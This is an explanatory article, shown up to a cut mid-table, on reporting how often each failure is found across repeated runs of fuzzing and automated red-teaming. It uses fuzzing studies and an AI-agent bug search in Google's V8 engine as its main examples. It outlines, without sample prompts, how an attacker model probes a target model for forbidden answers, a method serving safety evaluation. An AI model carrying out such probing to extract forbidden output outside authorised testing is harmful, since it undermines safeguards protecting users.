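# Reporting how often each unsafe behaviour is found across repeated runs of automated red-teaming

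## Fuzzing, automated red-teaming and why runs are repeated

In fuzzing, a tool called a fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs and checking which ones make it crash. Automated red-teaming applies a similar idea to AI models. A program, often another AI model, writes prompts, sends them to the model under test, and checks whether the replies are unsafe by some stated standard. Both methods depend heavily on chance, so two runs with identical settings can find different failures.

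To deal with this, fuzzing researchers recommend repeating the whole experiment many times and reporting how often each result occurred. Whether people who red-team AI models should publish the same figures depends partly on how useful the figures have been in fuzzing, and on how far fuzzing researchers follow their own advice.

### What a fuzzer does

Most modern fuzzers follow a loop that *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) sets out in pseudocode. The tester first supplies starting files, known as seed inputs. For a program that reads images, these might be a few small PNG files or just one empty file. The fuzzer picks a file, changes it at random (for example, by flipping a bit, deleting one, or inserting a random value) and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can replay the crash later. If the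 program doesn't crash but executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the queue for further changes. The fuzzer repeats this loop, commonly for 24 hours. Some fuzzers stop at the first crash, but AFL, which made this style of testing popular, continues and collects more.

A fuzzer makes much more progress if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Most random changes to an image file break it, and the program rejects it early on. Occasionally a changed file gets slightly further into the code, and later changes start from that file.

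The same step explains why runs diverge. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models fuzzing as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends on the current state. The state is the current input plus any information the fuzzer has stored about earlier ones. A lucky change in the first hour therefore affects what the fuzzer can reach in the tenth, and a second run without that change may spend the day testing a different part of the program.

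### What automated red-teaming does

A red team is a group of people who attack their own side's system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. For a chatbot, they write prompts that might elicit behaviour the developer has tried to prevent. In automated red-teaming, a machine writes the prompts.

The attacker may be a language model instructed to obtain a forbidden answer, or an optimiser, a program that changes a prompt in small steps to raise a numerical score. The model under test, called the target, replies to each prompt. A judge, which can be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether the reply counts as unsafe. In many designs the attacker uses this verdict to choose its next attempt, much as a fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code. The search ends when the attacker succeeds or runs out of attempts, time or money.

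Fuzzing and automated red-teaming have the same structure, but red-teaming relies on a judge's verdict where fuzzing relies on a crash, and a verdict is much easier to dispute.

### Runs, configurations and discovery rates

A *run* is one execution of the search that starts with nothing carried over from any other run and ends when a fixed budget is spent. Fuzzing papers usually call this a "trial" or "campaign". If a tester stops a fuzzer after ten hours and later restarts it with the same queue for ten more, that is one run of twenty hours.

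A *configuration* is everything that stays the same across a set of runs: the search design, the target's version and settings, the seed inputs, the budget and, for red-teaming, the attacker model and the judge. The random seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator and is separate from the seed inputs, normally changes from run to run.

A *finding* is a distinct bug or unsafe behaviour, counted only after someone has confirmed it and merged its duplicates. Its *discovery rate per run* is the fraction of a configuration's runs that found it.

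An invented example shows why this last figure is useful. Two tools each test the same program ten times. Tool A finds the same four bugs in nine runs and none in the tenth. Tool B finds those four bugs in one run and none in the other nine.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the best run | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct bugs over all ten runs | 4 | 4 |
| Discovery rate per run of each bug | 0.9 | 0.1 |
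| Average number of bugs per run | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Reporting only the best run, or the number of distinct bugs found across all runs, would give four bugs for both tools. But a developer who runs tool B once has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and may well conclude that the program has no bugs. Even three runs of tool B would find the bugs only about 27% of the time.

The average number of bugs found per run distinguishes these tools, but it can fail to distinguish others. Suppose tool C finds bugs 1 and 2 in every run and never finds 3 or 4, while tool D finds each of the four in half its runs. Both average two bugs per run, but with enough runs only tool D will find all four. The discovery rate therefore describes a single finding under a single configuration, not a tool as a whole.

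The share of runs that find a given behaviour is also easy to confuse with the share of all executed inputs that trigger a bug, which Xu and colleagues use to measure a fuzzer. A fuzzer can score well on the second measure by repeatedly hitting one easy bug within a run, which has little to do with whether the next run will find a hard one.

### How fuzzing came to repeat its runs

Before 2018, many fuzzing papers seem to have relied on a single run. Klees and colleagues reviewed how new tools had been tested in 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018. Seventeen papers did not give the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred from context that each had used only one. The other fifteen repeated their experiments, but twelve of those gave no indication of how widely the results varied.

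Klees and colleagues tested one defence of the single run, that luck should even out if the run is long enough. They used AFL and AFLFast, a modified AFL whose inventors had reported that it did better. They ran both on five programs for 24 hours at a time, generally at least thirty times per configuration. The whole study used more than 50,000 hours of processor time.

Results varied so much between runs that comparing one run of each fuzzer could be misleading. On nm, a small utility that lists the symbols in a compiled program, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run about 800. Those two runs alone would suggest that AFL was better, but over thirty runs the median was around 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. On the video tool FFmpeg, AFL's best run reached 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst only 150, yet the medians were 382.5 and 369.5, and the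 difference was not statistically significant. On gif2png, AFLFast had a median of 51 crashes to AFL's 39, but even with thirty runs of each, that difference was not statistically significant either.

Repeating the runs did not fully settle which fuzzer was better, because the result also depended on the configuration. On nm, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL 448 when the seed input was an empty file, but the medians were 24 and 23 when the seed was one small valid file. The length of the run mattered too. In another set of runs on nm, no AFL run had found any crashes after six hours, while AFLFast had a median of four. By 24 hours AFL was ahead, 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped at six hours would have had solid statistics for the opposite conclusion from one who stopped at 24.

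All of these figures count crashing inputs, but many inputs can trigger the same bug. For example, a single missing length check can crash a program on any input that is too long. To reduce this overcounting, AFL counts a crash as "unique" only if it took a branch in the code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had taken. Klees and colleagues tested this method on cxxfilt, a program that decodes the names compilers give to C++ functions. They built 812 later versions of it, one for each change developers had made to the relevant code, and ran 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs on every version. If an input stopped crashing the program after a particular fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix repaired.

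Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, or more than 6,300 "unique" crashes per bug. A rival method, which groups crashes by the last few functions the program had called, did far better but still overcounted by a factor of 66. About 16% of its groups also mixed crashes from different bugs, so a researcher who kept one example per group could miss a real bug.

AFLFast's advantage mostly disappeared once the crashes were sorted by bug. The evidence for it was very strong when counting crashes (p = 10<sup>-10</sup>) but weak when counting bugs (p = 0.066). The sorted data also came close to giving a discovery rate for each bug. Three of the nine bugs turned up in every run, and no run found all nine. One bug accounted for only two of the crashing inputs, so at most two runs can have found it, and a researcher who did a single run would very probably have missed it.

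The large spread between runs is in the number of crashes, and Klees and colleagues accept that the spread in bugs might be smaller. They conclude that if the real differences are small, more runs are needed to detect them.

Overcounting can also hide bugs. The developers of Fuzzware, a fuzzer for firmware (the software built into devices), tested the firmware of a radio-controlled door lock and reported two bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for such fuzzers, re-examined the roughly 1,600 crashes Fuzzware had produced, a number inflated by one easily triggered bug, and found a third bug. The papers on five other fuzzers that tested the same firmware had also missed it. Fuzzware had triggered the third bug, but the people sorting its crashes overlooked it, so any table of discovery rates would have wrongly given that bug's rate for Fuzzware as zero.

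### What fuzzing papers do now

The 2018 paper became the standard reference on how to evaluate a fuzzer. To see how much difference it made, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and closely read a random sample of 150.

| What the paper did | Papers out of 150 |
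|---|---|
| Ran at least one experiment for 24 hours | 84 |
| Used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 83 |
| Did not give the number of runs | 21 |
| Used no statistical test | 94 |
| Gave no measure of uncertainty | 109 |
| Did not disclose which seed inputs it used | 75 |

More than half the papers in the 2018 survey left out the number of runs, compared with 14% in the later one. The samples differ, but it has clearly become normal to repeat the experiment and state how many times, though not to repeat it thoroughly. Klees and colleagues used thirty runs and recommended "sufficiently many", which Schloegel and colleagues found that authors interpret in practice as anything from three to twenty.

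With very few runs, a statistical test can be unable to find a significant difference. The usual test in fuzzing, the Mann-Whitney U test, uses only the rank order of the results. If two fuzzers are run three times each, the six ranks can be divided between them in twenty ways. Even if every run of the new fuzzer beats every run of the old one, a split that clean in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. The result therefore cannot be significant at the customary 5% level, however large the difference. Twenty-two of the 150 papers applied the test to five runs or fewer.

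Fuzzing's guidelines are stricter than its average practice, and the typical paper from those years would fail them. Schloegel and colleagues ask for at least ten runs of at least 24 hours each, with a statistical test and some measure of uncertainty. Careful recent papers meet the first part. For example, *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026), which concerns the choice of seed inputs, repeats each run ten times for at least 24 hours. Anyone who says that AI red-teaming should copy fuzzing should say whether they mean the guidelines or the typical paper.

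Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight of the papers and could not fully confirm the claims they checked. The eight were not a random sample, since they had caught the reviewers' attention on first reading. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how common such problems are, though they reveal a lot about the forms the problems take.

The paper on FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the JavaScript engines in web browsers, reported up to 33% more code coverage (the share of a program's code that a test executes) than its rival Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the measurements, FuzzJIT covered between 2% and 12% less than Fuzzilli. The paper on DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose its mutations, reported the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, and the rerun confirmed this for 4 of 18. Schloegel and colleagues then replaced the evolutionary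 algorithm with random choice and saw no statistically significant difference. MemLock produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but when they traced the crashes to their causes, MemLock had found three bugs and AFL had found four. On another program, MemLock's claimed crashes appeared only after the limit on a type of memory was lowered, a step the MemLock paper did not mention.

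The problem with the PolyFuzz comparison was the seed files. In the published materials for one test, PolyFuzz had 58 seed files and a competitor had 39. Before any fuzzing began, PolyFuzz's seed files reached 814 branches in the code, while the competitor's reached 218. PolyFuzz's authors replied that all the fuzzers had received the same seed files in the original experiment, but they had not kept those files, so nobody can check this.

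Hardly any of this comes from too few runs. A hundred repetitions with unequal seed inputs would give a very precise result, but the comparison would still be unfair. A discovery rate has the same weakness. Readers learn little from "found in nine runs of ten" unless they also know the seed inputs, the versions, the memory limits and the time allowed.

### Benchmarks with known bugs

Repeated runs on ordinary software can't show how many bugs the program contains, and a bug that every run misses never appears in the results. Several groups have built benchmarks to address this problem and to let everyone test on the same programs.

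Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFUZZ*, ran eight fuzzers on twenty real programs, with thirty 24-hour runs of each fuzzer on each program. No fuzzer performed best on every program. One of their six groups of measures is "stability", which they propose measuring in two ways. The first is how much the total number of bugs found varies between runs, relative to its average. The second is the number of runs in which a fuzzer finds a specific bug, which gives the discovery rate per run when divided by the total number of runs.

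In their stability results, they unfortunately plot only the first measure, the total number of bugs found in each run. A fuzzer that found four bugs in every run would look perfectly stable on that plot, even if they were different bugs each time.

Li and colleagues also regard stability as less important than the number of bugs found. That is reasonable for someone choosing a tool. The fuzzer QSYM found 262 bugs that none of the other seven did, 204 of them in the network tool tcpdump, and few people would give those up for consistency. Stability matters more when the test is meant to show that a program is safe, because a clean result proves very little if the fuzzer finds a bug in only a few of its runs. The count of 262 may also be too high, since UNIFUZZ separates bugs by the type of fault and the last three functions the program had called, which is close to the method that overcounted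 by a factor of 66 on cxxfilt.

*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) removes the need to guess from crashes which bug a fuzzer hit. It puts 118 old bugs back into the current versions of seven widely used open-source programs by undoing the fixes. Next to each bug, a small check records when an input *reaches* the faulty code and when it *triggers* the fault.

Seven fuzzers each ran ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days on each program, using about 200,000 hours of processor time in total. In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Seventeen bugs were so easy that all seven fuzzers found them consistently, so if a new fuzzer misses one of them, something is wrong with the fuzzer.

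A bug in the image library libpng is at the other end. Only an image exactly 1,431,655,765 pixels wide triggers it. That number appears nowhere in the program's code, so a fuzzer that makes random changes has almost nothing to guide it to that width. Three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer also had to account for runs that missed a bug, which have no discovery time to average. Leaving these runs out would make the fuzzer look faster than it is, so they used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that estimates the probability that a bug is still undiscovered at each moment. When all runs have the same length, that probability at the end of the budget is one minus the discovery rate per run. The full curve shows how the discovery rate builds up over time.

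Run length also affected which bugs were found. Honggfuzz was quicker over 24 hours, but in the seven-day runs another fuzzer, MOPT-AFL, triggered 11 additional bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz triggered. Honggfuzz's discovery rate for those bugs was therefore zero at either length, while MOPT-AFL's was zero at 24 hours and above zero at seven days.

Some Magma bugs may be found in zero runs because they are impossible to trigger in the current version of the program. Only 54 of the 118 bugs had a known input that triggers them.

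Some fuzzing researchers prefer measuring code coverage to counting bugs. FuzzBench, a free testing service from Google, gives each fuzzer 20 runs of 23 hours on each program by default and records both, with coverage as the main measure. Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021), in *FuzzBench*, argue that bugs are too sparse for a fair comparison, because even a Magma program has only 7 to 22 of them, against many thousands of places in the code where a bug could be. Klees and colleagues had ranked bugs above coverage, because a fuzzer can cover more code and find hardly any more bugs. The argument for coverage is a serious one for comparing two tools, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely the next run is to find a particular bug.

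Metzman and colleagues also report that testing ten fuzzers on twenty programs, with twenty 24-hour runs for each pairing, takes about 11 years of processor time, which in 2021 could cost more than $2,000 on Google's cloud. Researchers repeat such experiments many times while they develop a tool, so the cost probably explains many of the three-run papers.

Benchmarks also need maintenance. By 2025 Magma had grown to 138 bugs, and its maintainers found that changes in the underlying programs had broken 57 of them. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe the repaired version, which has 127 bugs in nine programs, and count at least 45 papers that have used the benchmark since 2021. They ran three current fuzzers on the new version for 24 hours. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40 of the bugs, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together the three triggered 43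 bugs and missed the other 84.

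## Reading a table of rediscovered bugs

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) reports how many repeated runs found each bug, a figure that fuzzing papers often leave out. AI agents do the searching, but the target is still an ordinary program, so confirming that a bug is real is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty in reading the results comes from the counting.

### The experiment

The target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Google fuzzes V8 continuously, so few easy bugs are left. Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours and found no bugs.

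Their own tool, AFuzz, uses reports of old bugs as its seed inputs. An agent (a language model that can read files and run programs over many steps) reads a report and works out what mistake caused the bug. It then looks for the same mistake elsewhere in V8 and writes a small program to test each suspicion. For example, one report concerned a V8 compiler that stored a count in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler and wrote a test that pushed the count to 66,000. Google paid $11,000 for that bug. In about a month, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 of 3,146 old reports and found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates.

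Park and Yun wanted to know how best to divide the work among agents. In the four-stage pipeline, one agent analyses the old bug, a second looks for similar places in the code, a third tries to trigger a bug there, and a fourth checks the result. The three-stage pipeline merges the second and third jobs, and the one-stage pipeline gives one agent all four jobs. Each pipeline ran at high, medium and low "effort", a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. All nine configurations used Claude Opus 4.6.

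A first round of searches with these configurations found 21 distinct bugs. Park and Yun then ran every configuration five more times on each seed that had led to a bug, and counted how often each bug came back. Each configuration could make at most 105 rediscoveries (21 bugs times five runs). There were slightly fewer than 21 seeds, because two of the old reports had each led to two bugs.

A run here is one pass over one seed, so the rates measure how often the agents find a bug when they already have the right old report. In the month-long search, AFuzz processed only about a quarter of the reports. It could easily have missed a bug that is found in five runs out of five, because it had not yet reached that bug's seed.

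The four-stage pipeline also keeps a record of the ideas it has tested so that it doesn't repeat them from one seed to the next. That record has to be empty at the start of each rerun, or the rerun would skip the idea that led to the bug the first time. Two bugs came back in all five high-effort runs of this pipeline, so the record was presumably empty when each run began.

### The counts for each bug

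The table lists 11 of the 21 bugs. The first three number columns show how many of the five high-effort runs found each bug, and the last shows the total across all nine configurations.

| Bug | Four-stage | Three-stage | One-stage | All configurations (45 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover state in the ARM assembler | 5 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Stack overflow when resuming a generator function | 5 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
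| Missing check when parsing a return statement | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Writing to a buffer that should be read-only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong subtraction in loop unrolling | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Missing check on the keyword "using" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Resource released twice in a for loop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Signed and unsigned numbers confused | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Undefined" turned into "not a number" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
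| Wrong code for clamping numbers on RISC-V chips | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump too long on LoongArch chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The number of rediscoveries varies widely between rows. The first two bugs account for 57 of the experiment's 154 rediscoveries, while seven of the 21 bugs each reappeared in only one of the 45 runs.

Zeros in the table need careful reading because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, no successes in the observed runs does not mean the true probability of success is zero. Five runs will miss a bug with a discovery rate of 0.2 about a third of the time. More than half the cells in the full table are zeros, yet every bug was found again under at least one configuration. The four-stage pipeline found one bug, a missing check on arrays, twice at medium effort but never at high effort. Less reasoning may have helped,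 but luck explains the difference equally well.

### Found once or found often

Park and Yun summarise each configuration with two numbers. The first, which they call pass@5, is the number of the 21 bugs that were rediscovered at least once in five runs. The second is the total number of rediscoveries, out of a possible 105.

| Pipeline | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
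| Four-stage | 15 bugs, 32 rediscoveries | 9 bugs, 19 rediscoveries | 4 bugs, 12 rediscoveries |
| Three-stage | 8 bugs, 15 rediscoveries | 11 bugs, 19 rediscoveries | 5 bugs, 8 rediscoveries |
| One-stage | 13 bugs, 25 rediscoveries | 9 bugs, 17 rediscoveries | 6 bugs, 7 rediscoveries |

The four-stage pipeline at high effort did best on both counts. It found 15 of the 21 bugs across five runs per seed, but a single run per seed found 6.4 on average, and eight of the 15 appeared in exactly one run. Someone who sees only "15 of 21" might wrongly expect a single run per seed to find most of the bugs.

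At low effort, the four-stage pipeline made the most rediscoveries but found the fewest distinct bugs, because nine of its 12 rediscoveries were of the two easy bugs at the top of the first table. The one-stage pipeline made only seven rediscoveries, but they covered six bugs. Which pipeline did better depends on whether the tester wants to find the same bugs reliably or find many different ones.

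People who test AI agents on coding tasks use similar measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k do. With k = 1, both are the average success rate. In the paper's tests, one agent attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% with five attempts allowed, but only 15.5% if all five had to succeed. For the four-stage pipeline at high effort, the same three figures are 30%, 71% and 10%. For the one-stage pipeline they are 24%, 62% and zero, because it missed every bug in at least one of its five runs.

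The counts also show what fewer runs would have found. If c runs out of m found a bug, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one that found it is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a bug found in one run of five. There are ten possible pairs of runs and six of them miss it, so two runs would find it 40% of the time. Adding this up over all 21 bugs gives the average number each pipeline would find at high effort:

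| Runs per seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage | 6.4 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15 |
| One-stage | 5.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 13 |

The fifth run still adds 1.6 bugs for each pipeline, so neither had found all the bugs it could. A pass@5 figure therefore depends partly on the choice to stop at five runs, and it is not comparable with a pass@10 from another paper.

For conventional fuzzing, *FirmReBugger* reports a similar pair of numbers. The first is how many bugs each fuzzer triggered at least once in ten runs, and the second is the fuzzer's "consistency", the average share of runs that triggered each bug. Dividing AFuzz's rediscoveries by 105 is the same calculation as consistency. *FirmReBugger* recommends reading both numbers together, because consistency alone doesn't show how many different bugs a fuzzer can find.

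Counts alone don't show which bugs each run found. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. Two identical runs reproduced similar numbers, 56 and 52, but 11 bugs were reproduced only in the first run and seven only in the second, so 63 were reproduced at least once. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of the image library Pillow by a tool that asks a language model to judge suspicious pieces of code. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 places, but only 56 of the 243 different places reported overall came up in every scan. Nobody ran code to confirm those reports, so they show how consistent the model's judgement is but are weak evidence of how many bugs Pillow has.

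### What the average hides

The four-stage pipeline at high effort has an average discovery rate of 32/105, or 0.305. The data allow a check on whether this rate applies to every bug. If it did, five runs would miss a given bug with probability 0.695<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.16, and would find around 17.6 of the 21 bugs at least once, but the runs found 15.

That gap is suggestive, but chance could produce it. The full spread of the counts is better evidence:

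| Runs that found the bug | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs expected if all had a rate of 0.305 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Bugs observed | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If all the bugs were equally hard to find, fewer of them would have turned up in very many or very few of the runs, and more would have fallen in between. Two bugs turned up in every run, which would happen less than once in 500 such experiments if all the bugs were equally hard. The same two also turned up most often across the other configurations, so they do seem to be easier to find.

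An average rate makes a search look more thorough than it is, which matters when deciding how many runs to do. If every bug had a rate of 0.305, ten runs would find nearly all of them. When rates vary, early runs find the easy bugs and later runs mostly find them again, while a bug with a rate of 0.05 still has a 60% chance of being missed in all ten runs.

Rates also vary between targets. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models review ten small JavaScript programs five times each. The list of reference bugs came from the security company Snyk's own scanner. When a model found a bug on that list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases, counting each model setting separately). The equivalent figure for AFuzz's best configuration is two of 15. Snyk's programs were tiny, and many of the bugs were of familiar kinds. The scoring was also generous,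 since a model got credit for naming the right type of bug without having to point to the right line.

The models' other reports were much less consistent, and 80 of 161 appeared in only one run. Even a consistent report can be wrong. In one program, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database, but the function only printed its input and there was no database.

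### Four stages against one

At high effort, the four-stage pipeline had the higher count for 12 bugs and the one-stage pipeline for eight. Neither found the remaining bug. The four-stage pipeline also had the higher total, 32 to 25, so it appears to have done better.

The evidence for a win is weak. In twelve of those 20 differences, the two pipelines' counts differ by only one run. If neither pipeline had any advantage, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. The widest gap is on the return-statement bug, which the four-stage pipeline found four times and the one-stage pipeline once. Even if both were equally good at finding that bug, its five discoveries would split that unevenly about one time in five. The bugs are also not all independent evidence, because two of the eight that favour the one-stage pipeline are RISC-V bugs from the same seed.

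Ranking the pipelines would also require deciding which bugs matter. The one-stage pipeline found the loop-unrolling bug in four runs, and the four-stage pipeline found it in two. That bug made V8 treat 3 − i as i − 3 when predicting how often a loop would repeat, so a test program that should have returned 5 returned 2. Someone worried about silently wrong results might care more about that bug than about several missing checks in the parser.

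The two pipelines seem to complement each other. Together they found 20 of the 21 bugs, but that took ten runs per seed, and ten runs of the four-stage pipeline alone might have found as many.

### How a bug gets into the table

All 21 bugs are in the table because an earlier run found them. Park and Yun rightly excluded that first discovery from the five reruns, but it still determined which bugs they counted.

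Suppose, for example, that a program has ten easy bugs, each with a discovery rate of 0.9, and 100 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.05. One search will find, on average, nine easy bugs and five hard ones. If the tester reruns the search and counts only those 14, their average rate comes out at about 0.6, while the true average over all 110 bugs is below 0.13. The reruns measure those 14 bugs fairly, but they leave out 95 of the hard ones.

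The same effect can favour some configurations over others. In the first round, with 100 seeds each, the four-stage pipeline found nine bugs and the one-stage pipeline found eight at high effort, while the one-stage pipeline at low effort found none. The configurations that found more bugs therefore supplied more of the set on which all nine configurations were later compared. This may explain some of high effort's advantage in the table. Readers can't correct for it, because the table doesn't record which configuration first found each bug.

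One remedy is to take the list of bugs from a source other than the scans. For its test on Pillow, *The History Is the Detector* used an old version of the library and listed 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed. Ten scans found four of these at least once, and a typical scan found one. The tool had discarded or never considered 16 of the 21 before the language model was given any code, so no number of reruns would have recovered them. A table listing only the vulnerabilities found by the scans would have had four rows, with no sign of the other 17.

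An outside list is also biased, because it contains only bugs that somebody found by some method. Most of the programs in *FirmReBugger* come from papers on earlier fuzzers, which could favour those fuzzers. To limit this, the benchmark draws on many tools and adds three new programs with 15 new bugs. A list of V8 bugs found by human auditors or other fuzzers would be a useful second test for AFuzz, which would probably have lower discovery rates on it.

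### What the money buys

The first round of searches also shows how far the ranking depends on the budget. Park and Yun compared the pipelines once with 100 seeds each and once with about $1,000 each. These are the results at high effort:

| Limit | Four-stage | Three-stage | One-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds | 9 bugs for $2,846 | 3 bugs for $1,583 | 8 bugs for $1,189 |
| About $1,000 | 3 bugs from 39 seeds | 3 bugs from 62 seeds | 8 bugs from 82 seeds |

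The four-stage pipeline found one more bug than the single agent when both ran on the same number of seeds, but five fewer when both had the same budget, because it spent more than twice as much on each seed and so got through fewer than half as many. Park and Yun recommend four stages when seeds are limited and one stage when money is limited. They noticed that the single agent often handed parts of the job to sub-agents and kept a to-do list, which may explain why it did so well without separate stages.

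The rediscovery counts have the same problem, because they compare five runs of each pipeline without adjusting for cost. In the first round, a four-stage run cost an average of $28.50 per seed and a one-stage run $11.90. If the reruns cost about the same, two four-stage runs cost nearly as much as five one-stage runs. By the earlier calculation, two four-stage runs would find 9.4 of the 21 bugs on average, and five one-stage runs would find 13. So the one-stage pipeline looks better per dollar here too, even though it does worse on both published totals.

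A lead of nine bugs to eight, from one search each, is far too small to show which design is better, and Park and Yun say they cannot confidently name one. In another test, picking seeds at random found six bugs, while their own method of choosing seeds found three. They called that result inconclusive too, because the numbers were so small.

### Five runs, and a model that may change

Park and Yun say they needed more repetitions for statistical confidence but could not afford them. Five runs is half the minimum that Böhme and colleagues recommend for ordinary fuzzing, according to Schloegel and colleagues' summary of their guidelines. At the first round's average prices, the five reruns under all nine configurations would have cost roughly $10,000, and thirty about $60,000. Park and Yun might have spent limited money better by dropping most of the nine configurations and running the remaining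 two or three many more times.

They also worried that the model might change without notice during the experiment. They fixed the versions of the two tools AFuzz is built on, Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, but Claude itself runs on Anthropic's servers. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made these tools worse for some users. One lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for about a month. Another contained a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code.

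AFuzz may have been unaffected by all three. Park and Yun set the effort level themselves and used fixed versions of the tools, and Anthropic says that its API, which gives programs direct access to the model, was unaffected. But Anthropic also says that it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Five runs per configuration would be unlikely to reveal such a change. If one pipeline ran mostly before a change and another mostly after, the effect would look like a difference between the pipelines. Alternating the configurations over the same days would at least spread the effect evenly across them.

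## Where searching a language model differs from fuzzing a program

AFuzz's results vary because its agents behave differently from one run to the next. V8, the program they search, responds almost identically whenever it runs a given test. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a prompt that produced a failure once may not produce it again. The discovery rate doesn't measure how reliably a prompt reproduces a failure.

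### Three kinds of search

| | Fuzzer against a program | AI agent against a program | AI agent against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the search | Random changes to inputs | Randomly drawn text, changing tools and servers | Randomly drawn text, changing tools and servers |
| Chance in the target | Usually little | Usually little | Normally every reply is a random draw |
| How to check a failure | Run the input again | Run the test program again | Send the prompt again several times and judge each reply |

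An AI agent has more sources of chance than a conventional fuzzer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead an agent to open a different file or send a different search query, which changes everything it does afterwards. The paper also lists sources of chance outside the model, such as web pages that change, tools that time out and hidden conditions on a provider's servers. Fixing the random seed does not control these outside sources.

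Some of AFuzz's randomness is deliberate. The agents tended to read only the newest entries in V8's history of code changes, so Park and Yun shuffled the list. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Security* that an agent's results become harder to reproduce as its plan depends more on what it sees along the way.

When the target is a program, though, this randomness affects only whether the agent finds the bug. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes asking OpenAI's o3 model 100 times to look for bugs in the same piece of Linux kernel code, which contained a bug Heelan had already found by hand. The bug was present in all 100 runs, but o3 found it in eight and reported no bug at all in 66.

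Execution also settles most arguments about whether a bug is real, because anyone who doubts a report can run the test program themselves. The last agent in AFuzz's pipeline runs each successful test program again. Some cases still require judgement. V8 sometimes shuts itself down by design when it detects a problem, which looks like a crash but usually isn't a bug, so AFuzz warns its agents about this.

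### Discovery rate and replay rate

A saved prompt that once made a language model give an unsafe reply may not do so again. The *replay rate* is the share of fresh attempts in which a saved input makes the target fail again. It depends only on the input and the target, whereas the discovery rate per run also depends on the search.

The two are related. Suppose a run sends a fixed list of m prompts, and their chances of producing a certain behaviour are q₁, q₂, …, qₘ. The chance that the run finds the behaviour is

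1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₘ)

The discovery rate is the probability that a run finds the behaviour with a given list of prompts, averaged over all the lists the attacker might write. Let q be the probability that a given input triggers the behaviour. For a program that always reacts the same way to the same input, each q is either 0 or 1, so a run finds the bug exactly when it tries at least one input that triggers it. For a model, a run can find a behaviour either by writing one very effective prompt or by sending many weak ones, one of which happens to work.

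In an invented example, searches find behaviour A in 60% of runs, but a saved prompt for it works only 5% of the time. They find behaviour B in 10% of runs, and a saved prompt for it works 95% of the time. A run that sends 18 prompts, each with a 5% chance of success, will find A about 60% of the time. B is more like a conventional bug, with a trigger that is hard to find but reliable.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
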